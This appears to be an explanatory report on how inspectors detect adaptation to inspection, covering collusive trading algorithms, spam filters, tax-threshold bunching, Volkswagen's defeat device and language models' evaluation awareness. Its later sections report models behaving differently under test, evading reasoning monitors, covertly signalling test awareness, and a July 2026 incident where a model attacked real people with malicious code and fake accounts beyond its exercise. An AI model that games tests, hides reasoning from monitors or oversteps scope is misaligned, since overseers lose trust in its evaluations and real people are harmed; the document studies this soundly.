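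With a lot of noise, the algorithms again earned profits above the competitive level, but they did not punish each other. When one algorithm traded too much, the other did not react, and the first went straight back to its usual trading. The algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning bias. An algorithm that buys a lot loses heavily if noise traders happen to be buying too, because the price may rise above what the asset is worth. It then lowers its estimate for large purchases and stops making them, so it seldom finds out that the loss was bad luck. After a lucky gain, it repeats the purchase and corrects its estimate. Over time, the algorithm therefore comes to underestimate large trades. The bias also appeared when there were few information-insensitive investors, whatever the level of noise.

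Dou and colleagues call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". They acknowledge that the bias may count only as spurious collusion in the terms that Calvano and colleagues use for pricing algorithms. The algorithms that use a price trigger are reactive, like the Q-learners that retaliate against price cuts. Dou and colleagues explain that these algorithms do not infer from a large price movement that someone has cheated.

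### Could a supervisor tell these mechanisms apart?

The simulations suggest several differences, some of them easier to observe than others.

| Feature | Price trigger | Learning bias | What a supervisor could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading after a large price surprise | More aggressive for about two periods | Unchanged | Each trader's orders before and after |
| Profits when noise increases | Fall | Rise | Profits, but not the competitive level to compare them with |
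| Profits when algorithms value the future more | Rise | Barely change | Nothing, without access to the software |
| Investors who lose most | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders | Who took the other side of each trade, but not always why |

The response to a price surprise is the most promising sign. A supervisor would not have to force anyone to trade, because an unusually large order from an outsider could move the price by chance. In the low-noise simulation, though, a large enough order would almost never occur, because the smallest one that set off punishment was more than 25 times the standard deviation of noise trading, according to the model's parameters. In a somewhat noisier market, surprises of that size would be common, but the noise would make the response harder to detect.

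The response was also small, changing the algorithms' orders by a few per cent on average. The researchers measured it by averaging 10,000 simulated paths in each of 1,000 sessions, but a supervisor has only one history of each market. In the simulation, every asset's true value becomes known at the end of the period, which shows whether a price had moved too far. This is roughly true of a futures contract about to expire, but not of an ordinary share. Traders may also become more aggressive after a large price movement simply because there is news.

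A supervisor can identify the traders from exchange records, while the algorithms have only the price. The supervisor could therefore check whether one firm's unusually large orders regularly make another firm trade more aggressively. If the second firm never reacts, a price trigger is unlikely, but low trading volumes could still result from honest caution or a learning bias.

### Algorithms that plan ahead

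The planning algorithms that Goldstein describes, which look ahead instead of only reacting, leave a more visible trace. They trade alongside "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because the price has been rising. When the asset's value really does increase, the algorithms buy heavily together and push the price higher than the increase justifies. They then sell to the investors who followed them, and the price falls sharply.

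*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why creating and exploiting a bubble together is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once a bubble is large, each algorithm has an incentive to sell before the others. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish an algorithm that failed to help. The simulated algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, and they converged on creating and exploiting bubbles when feedback trading was strong.

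The reactive algorithms trade less on good news than competitors would, while the planners trade more and then reverse. A supervisor could see several firms build up positions after the same news and sell them at about the same time without bad news to explain it. Honest momentum traders, who also buy rising assets and sell when the rise slows, would leave a similar record. A firm that tends to begin buying before the feedback investors and to sell while they are still buying may be leading them instead of following the trend, or it may just be faster.

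Buying now to make others buy later is second-order anticipation, but a supervisor who saw only the trades could not rule out that a reactive algorithm had learned the same sequence.

### Judging effects instead of intent

Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of intent when the traders are algorithms. Both mechanisms in the collusion study made markets less liquid and prices less informative, and a rule that requires evidence of intent would not address those harms. The case for dropping that requirement is stronger for the planning algorithms, because they also make prices more volatile.

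Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. This is partly a dispute about words, because Dou and colleagues define AI collusion by its outcome and say that it involves neither agreement nor intent. But supervisors also face a practical problem, because lawful traders hold back too. In the example above, a competitor buys 333 units and a cartel member buys 250. A pension fund that spreads its purchases over a day to avoid raising the price also buys less at a time than it could, and so does a risk-averse firm. Unless supervisors know what a trader knew about the asset, they cannot say how much it should have bought. A rule against trading too cautiously would therefore catch many lawful traders, and a firm could comply only by taking larger risks.

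The objection is weaker against an effects-based rule for spoofing. Whatever the trader knew, a supervisor can see from the log that large orders disappear whenever they are about to fill, while the trader lets small orders on the other side fill. European law already judges such orders by the signals they send, and its exception for legitimate reasons gives market makers a defence. The objection is stronger when the penalty is criminal. When Coscia argued that the American law was too vague, the court answered that the need to prove intent limits whom prosecutors can charge. Without that requirement, traders who cancel most of their orders for ordinary reasons would have good reason to fear prison.

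The AFM puts more weight on how firms control their software. It holds them fully accountable for their algorithms' behaviour, however complex the technology, and reports that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, takes the same view of firms' duties under EU investment rules. Existing rules require that trading algorithms not behave in unintended ways and that firms be able to reconstruct trading decisions. The AFM wants firms to show that their safeguards against manipulation still work after an algorithm has been deployed and retrained, since retraining can weaken them. It also proposes that firms keep at least a record of model versions, retraining, changes to the objective and human interventions.

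These records could partly replace the testimony that Park gave. If an algorithm began placing decoy orders in March, they would show whether someone had changed its objective in February or whether it had learned the behaviour without such a change. They might not explain why it placed a particular order, and the AFM warns that it is difficult to work out an opaque model's intent or decision logic afterwards. But a supervisor could penalise a firm for failing to test for spoofing, or for ignoring signs of it, without proving that anyone meant to mislead the market.

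## How do inspectors recognise someone who has adapted to the inspection?

Spam filters, fraud teams and tax authorities apply rules to people who want to get around them. Spammers reword messages that a filter blocks, and firms adjust accounts that would attract an auditor. This makes inspection harder, but inspectors can test for it by changing the rule to see whether the behaviour changes in response.

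Most drift in behaviour has nothing to do with inspectors. The vocabulary of email changes with the news, and firms' revenues rise with inflation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out that methods for handling ordinary drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier that sorts them. If the wording of spam changes the day after a filter is changed, while other email stays the same, ordinary drift is an unlikely explanation.

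### A game between a filter and a spammer

Dalvi and colleagues model spam filtering as a game. The filter scores each message by how much more common its words are in spam than in legitimate email, and blocks messages that score above a threshold. The spammer knows the filter's rule and can alter a message, but each alteration reduces the spammer's payoff. In their experiments, the spammer gains 20 points for getting a message through and loses 1 point for each word changed.

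Suppose a message scores 3 points above the threshold and each change lowers its score by 1.1. Three changes get it through and are worth making, but a fourth would gain nothing. A message 30 points above the threshold would need 28 changes, which is more than getting through is worth, so the spammer leaves it alone. Altered messages therefore tend to end up just below the threshold.

A filter that expects this can look for messages that a spammer would have produced. For each message x′ that arrives, it estimates how often spam would take that form after the spammer's changes:

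P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum covers every original message x that the spammer would have turned into x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. So a harmless-looking message can count as probable spam if it is the easiest disguise for many common spam messages.

The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. After a simulated spammer added words, it missed all 481, while a second filter, built to counter such changes, missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164. The second filter also blocked slightly fewer legitimate messages, because a spammer who adapts rarely sends undisguised spam, so a message that looks like undisguised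 spam is more likely to be innocent. The simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy that the second filter was built to counter, so these results show how well a filter can do when its designers know the spammer's costs and methods, which real inspectors have to guess.

When the two sides kept responding to each other, the game never settled. Words that the spammer added became common in spam and stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. The words then began to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. An observer could test whether the spammer is responding to the filter by retraining the filter less often and checking whether the cycle slows down too.

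By the definitions used here, the spammer shows second-order anticipation because it chooses words for their effect on what the filter does. The filter shows first-order anticipation because it predicts the spammer's changes and makes the best reply to them.

### Choosing a rule with the reply in mind

*Strategic Classification* (2015) changed the order of play so that a "Jury" commits to a rule first, knowing that a "Contestant" will see it and alter their data if the benefit outweighs the cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data, so it has to choose a rule that will still work after they alter it, which is second-order anticipation by the inspector. For some kinds of cost, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, but in general even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable.

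Later researchers relaxed the assumptions. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the inspector doesn't know how hard it is for people to alter their data and has to learn this from how they respond to successive rules. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers agents that return repeatedly, such as a tutoring school that prepares students for the same exam each year. Research summarised in *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) found that when people take time to adapt, the game can reach two different equilibria, depending on whether the inspector acts proactively or reactively.

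People who adapt to a rule may be improving rather than cheating. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants polish their résumés, while others contribute more code, which may make them better engineers. Both groups have adapted to the rule, and telling them apart requires a causal model of which changes affect the quality the company cares about. Raising a standard to keep out people who game it also makes it harder for honest people to meet, and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures that burden.

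### Bunching below a threshold

If a rule applies only above some threshold, people who adapt to it should cluster just below, as altered spam does. Economists call this *bunching*. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied it in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Firms on either side of the threshold face the same taxes and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. A firm therefore has a reason to stay below €6 million.

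The researchers used 285,570 annual reports from 1995 to 2007 by firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They sorted the firms into narrow revenue bands and fitted a smooth curve to the number of firms in each band, leaving out the bands around the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms would have reported each revenue without the threshold. The counts below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and they give results close to those of the study.

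| Reported revenue (€ million) | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7–5.8 | 104 | 112 | +8 |
| 5.8–5.9 | 102 | 129 | +27 |
| 5.9–6.0 | 100 | 161 | +61 |
| 6.0–6.1 | 98 | 65 | −33 |
| 6.1–6.2 | 96 | 71 | −25 |
| 6.2–6.3 | 94 | 76 | −18 |
| 6.3–6.4 | 92 | 79 | −13 |
| 6.4–6.5 | 90 | 83 | −7 |

The *excess mass* is the number of extra firms below the threshold, which is 8 + 27 + 61 = 96. The analyst assumes these firms would otherwise have been above it, and so extends the excluded range upwards until the number of missing firms above the threshold is also 96.

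To express the response in euros, the analyst divides the excess of 96 firms by the expected number of firms per band just below the threshold, which averages 102. The result is 0.94 of a €100,000 band, or about €94,000. This is the average reduction in reported revenue, counting firms that did not respond. But 65 of the 98 firms expected just above the threshold are still there, so about two-thirds may find it too costly or difficult to move. If the same is true further up, the firms that do move must reduce their reported revenue by about €94,000 ÷ (33/98), or €280,000. The study itself estimated €94,000 on average and between €276,000 and €520,000 for firms that moved.

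Spain's lower corporate tax rate for small firms probably did not cause the pile at €6 million. The threshold for that rate rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period, but firms did not bunch below it, and the pile appeared at €6 million every year. The pile was also larger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, than among shops and restaurants. Auditors can check records of sales to businesses against the buyers' accounts, so firms that make these sales have more to fear from extra auditors.

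Firms might also have stayed small by producing less. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculated that the shares of revenue spent on materials and on wages would then both jump up at the threshold. Instead, the materials share fell by almost two percentage points, while the wage share rose by about one. This fits a mixture of hidden revenue, exaggerated purchases and under-reported wages below the threshold, though the researchers say the pattern does not identify cause and effect.

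Bunching is evidence that some firms in a population have adapted, but it doesn't identify which ones. In the table, 100 of the 161 firms in the last band below the threshold would have been there anyway, so an inspector who accused all 161 would be wrong about most of them.

*Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) compares agents by estimating how often each would make the same decision in similar cases. If one clinic reports a severe diagnosis more often than another for patients with the same recorded symptoms, it ranks higher for gaming. The ranking shows whom to investigate first, but even the lowest-ranked clinic may be gaming, and the highest-ranked one may have patients who are sicker than their records show.

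### A shift after an announcement

If inspectors announce a new rule in advance, they can see whether behaviour changes before anyone has experienced it. Tax authorities have tested this by sending people letters warning of an audit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite several experiments in which such letters significantly affected taxpayers' self-reported income or sales.

In an experiment published in 2001, Joel Slemrod and colleagues sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen Minnesota taxpayers, warning them that the state would examine their next returns closely. Recipients with low and middle incomes then increased their tax payments relative to a control group. The effect was stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as those with self-employment or farm income. High-income recipients, however, reported less tax than their control group, perhaps because they expected to negotiate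 with the auditor and started from a lower figure. An inspector who looked only for increases would have missed this response.

The difference between kinds of income matters because the authority already knows employees' wages from their employers' reports. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) write that in Italy and Denmark, people may fail to declare more than 40% of the income that nobody else reports. A warning about audits should mainly affect how much of that income people declare, whereas an economic boom would also raise wages.

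Random selection rules out drift, since both groups lived through the same year, but the letter may simply have reminded people to be careful or made them feel guilty. A second control group that received a friendly letter without a threat would help separate these effects. An authority that announces a rule to everyone at once has no control group and has to use other comparisons, such as people whom the rule does not cover. An absence of change is also hard to interpret. Spanish firms did not bunch below the threshold for the lower tax rate, although they clearly could respond to a threshold when they thought it worthwhile.

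### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

Inspectors can also compare how a subject behaves in announced and unannounced inspections. A standard emissions test resembles an announced inspection. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds, so its software can detect the test. Measurements on ordinary roads resemble an unannounced inspection.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements of three diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to do the work because some European diesels seemed to emit much more on the road than in tests. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, gives the award as about $69,000 and identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta,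 a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. They measured emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which the US limited to about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
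| Passat | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not measured | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on mountain roads |

The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Several innocent explanations fitted the results poorly. The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. Diesel cars usually emit more NOx just after a cold start, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the road results. Hills and the periodic cleaning of the exhaust filter raised emissions, but not nearly enough to explain the Jetta's results. A diesel could also meet the limit in most ordinary driving, as the BMW did.

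The gap varied. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged six times the limit but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a short road test under those conditions could have cleared it. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, and a gap alone would not have proved cheating. ICCT (2014) combined road data from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. Yacobucci (2015) notes in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the ICCT had found other diesels that exceeded the limits on the road, but that at that time only Volkswagen was accused of using a *defeat device*, which reduces emission controls outside the test.

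Manufacturers routinely tested their own cars after sale, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen a year, but neither programme had found the problem. When regulators followed up the university's results, Volkswagen at first blamed a software fault and offered a recall. It later admitted that the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on controls that did not operate in normal use. The EPA issued a notice of violation in September 2015.

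Regulators then made their tests less predictable. The EPA told manufacturers it might require additional testing, and California's air regulator, CARB, announced enhanced procedures for modern diesels. A copy of CARB's letter in the forum thread *Volkswagen Group Massive Emissions Fraud Scheme* mentions special driving cycles and conditions a car might meet in normal use.

*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports tests of a car on the standard European cycle and on two altered versions whose speeds never differed from it by more than 15 km/h. One version changed NOx emissions by about 24 milligrams per kilometre, while the other raised them by 404, to 3.24 times the standard result. In that second version the car emitted less carbon dioxide than in the standard cycle, so the engine had probably not burned more fuel. A large jump after a small change suggests that the controls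 depend closely on the test conditions, although it does not show why. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) argues that relying on one precisely defined cycle was a major weakness of the European system, and describes tests that allow many variations near the standard cycles.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) divides a defeat device into something that detects the test, something that switches the behaviour, and the resulting gap between behaviour in the test and outside it. Outside measurements can establish only the gap, because the other two are inside the system. Contag and colleagues found the code responsible for the gap in modern cars by analysing their software. According to the US Justice Department, engineers designed Volkswagen's software after the company realised that it could not build a diesel that both met the American limits and sold well enough.

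The engineers therefore did the anticipating, while the car's software followed fixed rules. The case shows how inspectors can catch behaviour that depends on a test, but not how such behaviour might emerge in a system without being designed in.

### Survivors that look adapted

A population can come to look adapted even if none of its members changes. Suppose 1,000 spammers each resend their own message unchanged every week, and 100 of the messages happen to get past the filter. Half of the remaining blocked spammers give up each week. After four weeks, about 56 blocked spammers and the 100 successful ones remain. The share of messages that get through has risen from 10% to 64%, although no spammer has reworded a message or predicted what the filter would do.

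This *selection* can also adapt to a change of rule. If newcomers copy the surviving messages with small random differences, a new filter will remove some versions and leave others to spread. The wording of spam will then change whenever the filter does, just as it would if spammers were studying the filter. The genetic algorithm that arrived at market manipulation in Mizuta's artificial market worked similarly. Companies that drop unprofitable pricing programs and copy profitable ones could do the same without meaning to.

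The most direct check is to follow individuals. Under pure selection, the average changes because some members leave, while those that remain behave as before. If the same spammers reword their messages after the filter changes, selection among spammers cannot fully explain the change. An inspector with only yearly totals cannot make this check. Even with detailed records, it may be inconclusive. *A Machine Learning Approach to Detect Strategic Behavior from Large-Population Observational Data* (2024), which studied players of a team video game, expects theoretical limits on distinguishing strategic behaviour from behaviour that is merely correlated.

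If extra audits had driven Spanish firms out of business, that selection would have left fewer firms above €6 million but no pile just below it. The standard calculation can obscure this difference because it assumes that the missing firms moved, so an analyst should check separately for an excess below the threshold. Selection could still produce a pile if firms that habitually reported slightly less than €6 million survived longer than others. But Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms stayed in the bunching range for at most two or three years in a row, which suggests that the firms there kept changing.

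Selection is a poor explanation for the response to the Minnesota letters, because people changed their returns before the promised examinations could have removed anyone.

Selection can create a gap between test results and normal use, but the gap is usually small. Suppose a manufacturer tries many engine settings that all emit exactly the legal limit on the road, and their laboratory results vary around that limit by 10%. If it keeps only the settings that pass, their laboratory results will average about 8% below the limit, even though nobody tuned them to the test. This kind of selection could not plausibly produce a thirtyfold difference. But if some settings happened to respond to a feature of the test itself, repeated selection could find and keep them, and the gap could grow much larger.

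Following individuals gives weaker evidence when they are learning systems, because trial-and-error learning is a kind of selection among the system's own actions. A program that keeps whichever responses pass inspection may come to behave differently in tests without predicting what an inspector will do. As with pricing algorithms, its first response to an announced rule would be more informative than its later ones.

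## Can outsiders tell that a language model knows it is being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Evaluators can ask a language model whether it is being tested, which they could not do with software like Volkswagen's, and they can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They still have to separate three questions: whether a model recognises a test when asked, whether it does so when nobody asks, and whether it behaves differently as a result.

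A model can be acting on a prediction about the observer only if its behaviour changes, and even then the change may be just a habit learned in training.

| Question | Usual measurement | Result if there is nothing to find |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise a test when asked? | It labels records of tests and of real use | 50% accuracy on an even split, or an AUROC of 0.5 |
| Does it recognise a test unasked? | A second model looks for statements about tests in what it writes | The same rate of statements in tests and in real use |
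| Does recognition change its behaviour? | It does the same task with different signs that it is in a test | No more difference than between identical runs |

### Asking the model

Early work used short excerpts. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Rudolf Laine and colleagues, 2024) includes 400 items, half resembling tests and half resembling real use, so guessing which is which scores 50%. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 open models on these items. Five scored between 47% and 52%, and the best, a small Gemma model, scored 77%.

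In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts of whole conversations and tasks from 61 sources. They measured *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The nine frontier models they tested scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on "agentic" transcripts, in which a model carries out a task with tools.

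Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated this test with 746 transcripts. The 413 test transcripts include benchmarks that AI companies use in their own safety reports. The 333 real ones are mostly chats that users shared and coding sessions that they published. After reading a transcript, the model answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange arose from a real need or whether someone constructed it to probe the model. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that say "test":

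P(eval) = (1/K) Σ vₖ

K is the number of questions, and vₖ is 1 if the answer to question k is "test" and 0 otherwise. If four of five answers are "test", the score is 0.8.

All 12 models tested did far better than guessing. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The mix of transcripts makes the task slightly easier. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a model that called every chat a test and every agentic task real would score about 0.60.

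Li and colleagues also found two sources of error in earlier measurements, the first being the choice of questions. Needham's group had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, which lowered the AUROC of some other models by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model from a list of 20 questions.

The second is which model wrote the replies in the real transcripts. Six models each judged real transcripts written by all six. Transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 received an average test score of 0.41, those by GPT models 0.53 and those by Gemini models 0.60, although none came from a test. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. An evaluator whose real transcripts came mostly from Claude would therefore overestimate how well a model recognises tests. The researchers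 recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test, and they offer a statistical correction when none exist.

Even with these controls, the result can depend on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind some realistic coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance, but it answered "test" about 90% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can consist of real work. An evaluator who used only one of the questions would have reported either almost no awareness or a great deal, depending on which one they chose.

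Asking the question may also put the idea of a test into the model's answer. If this raises every transcript's score equally, AUROC stays the same because the ranking does not change, but it may raise some scores more than others. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, so it would not distinguish a model that concealed its awareness from one that had none. Li and colleagues did not test this assumption.

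Li and colleagues treat a model's performance on a direct question as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. Manek's results give some reason to doubt this for small models. Manek also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values instead of its answers. In the smallest Llama model, the probe separated the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.87, while the model's own usable answers were right 51% of the time. The model's internal values therefore contained the information, but this does not show that the model used it.

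### Recognising a test or recognising its format

A model may label a multiple-choice question as a test simply because it is multiple choice. Benchmark questions tend to be formatted more tidily than real users' messages, so a high AUROC could come from format alone. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in some of its eight experiments on 37 open models. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger.

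On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

The researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which both the tests and the real-use prompts included some that looked like benchmark questions and some that looked like casual messages. Format alone no longer distinguished tests from real use, and the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. It labeled nearly every prompt in benchmark format a test, including almost all the real-use prompts in that format.

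Rewording had a similar effect. The researchers paraphrased items from the Situational Awareness Dataset without changing their meaning, and even the mildest paraphrases significantly reduced the accuracy of 13 of 36 models. Under heavier rewriting, Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its answers still carried information, but in reverse. Probes still detected the internal difference, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every set of rewrites. A method that uses only answers can therefore miss awareness, as well as mistake the effects of format for awareness.

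Nayan and colleagues also checked whether six measures of awareness agreed across models. Only one of the 15 pairs correlated significantly. They conclude that "awareness" covers at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, the ability to label tests (which depends largely on format), and how easily rewording disrupts that ability. With 32 to 36 models, correlations below about 0.33 would not have reached significance, so weaker links may exist. But an evaluator can't measure one of these things and infer the others from it.

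The exception was that models that were better at labelling tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed a harmful request. The correlation was strong (−0.79) and held after the researchers allowed for model size. If these models changed their behaviour because they spotted the test, one would expect the better labellers to change theirs more.

### Awareness that goes unmentioned

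Evaluators usually check whether a model recognises tests unasked by having a second model search its reasoning for statements such as "this looks like an evaluation". Companies report the results in *system cards*, documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. High rates can make other results hard to use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation so often.

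A low rate is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Anthropic models for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give its figures:

| Model | Identified tests when asked afterwards | Mentioned tests unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

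An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that its awareness of being tested had fallen by about four-fifths, although its answers when asked directly suggested that this awareness had nearly quadrupled.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so it would not be reassuring on its own if a later version mentioned tests less often.

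Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models represented internally with what they wrote. Probes of the internal representations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness of being tested. How test-like the probe scored a prompt was only weakly related to whether the model mentioned a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random internal direction did as well or better. All these prompts came from a single test, which limited the variation a correlation could detect. Still, the result does not support concluding that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one.

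Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model that would reveal when it believed it was being tested, even if it didn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training removed most of the discussion of tests from its reasoning but kept the sign. Only a reader who knew the code could tell that the symbol meant the model believed it was being tested. The researchers then told the trained model that it belonged to the fictional family, and the table compares its statements with the original model's.

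| Prompts | Original model mentions a test question | Trained model mentions a test question | Trained model adds the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 14.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, the trained model marked nearly every prompt as a test while mentioning tests half as often as the original model. The sign seems to track whether the model thinks it is being evaluated, and not just the format of the question. The rate at which the model used the sign on HarmBench rose to 94.3% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. With a prompt stating the opposite, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison. But in tasks with tools, the model rarely used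 the sign even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so the sign is a poor guide there.

The researchers then tested whether methods that read a model's internal values could predict the sign before it appeared. On four sets of prompts, the best version of each of three methods had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, and none was reliable across all four. The methods may have failed partly because the sign is an imperfect label. But if methods with full access to a model pick out individual cases this poorly, an outsider who reads only its outputs has little reason to expect to do better.

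### Does recognition change what a model does?

To measure a change in behaviour, Nayan and colleagues compared a model's responses to the same request in two contexts that differ in how much they resemble a test. They call the difference the *Safety Validity Gap*:

SVG = |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are the values of a safety measure, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, in the two contexts. Since the formula drops the sign, an evaluator also has to report in which context the model behaved more safely.

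In one experiment, researchers gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. To check for noise, they also ran identical harmless prompts through the same process, and the results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average.

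Mentioning a grader made the models safer, as one would expect if they behaved better for an evaluator, but saying that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect. The simplest explanation is probably that either sentence signalled that the answer mattered. An evaluator who had tested only the sentence about a grader would have seen a fall of 4.8 points and could easily have taken it for good behaviour under observation.

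The averages hide large differences between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of the time when a task was real and 10.7% when it was hypothetical. Its compliance hardly changed, because most of the missing refusals became ambiguous answers. Results also depended on the scoring method. In the 35-model experiment, 21 of 140 framing effects were significant when a language model judged the responses, but only one was significant when a keyword search was used.

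A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation can do harm. If some models do one and some the other, an average across models could show no change.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

A real incident let AISI examine the second possibility. In July 2026, it set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,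 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was not yet sure shortly afterwards "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode without internet access. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the earlier record of a model's work. The researchers stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, then added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs, they then let the model continue while another program simulated the responses of websites and tools. In others, they asked the model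 about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

Once about four edits had added evidence, most of the model's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model could therefore act on the summary, but information about who would suffer had not been enough to stop it.

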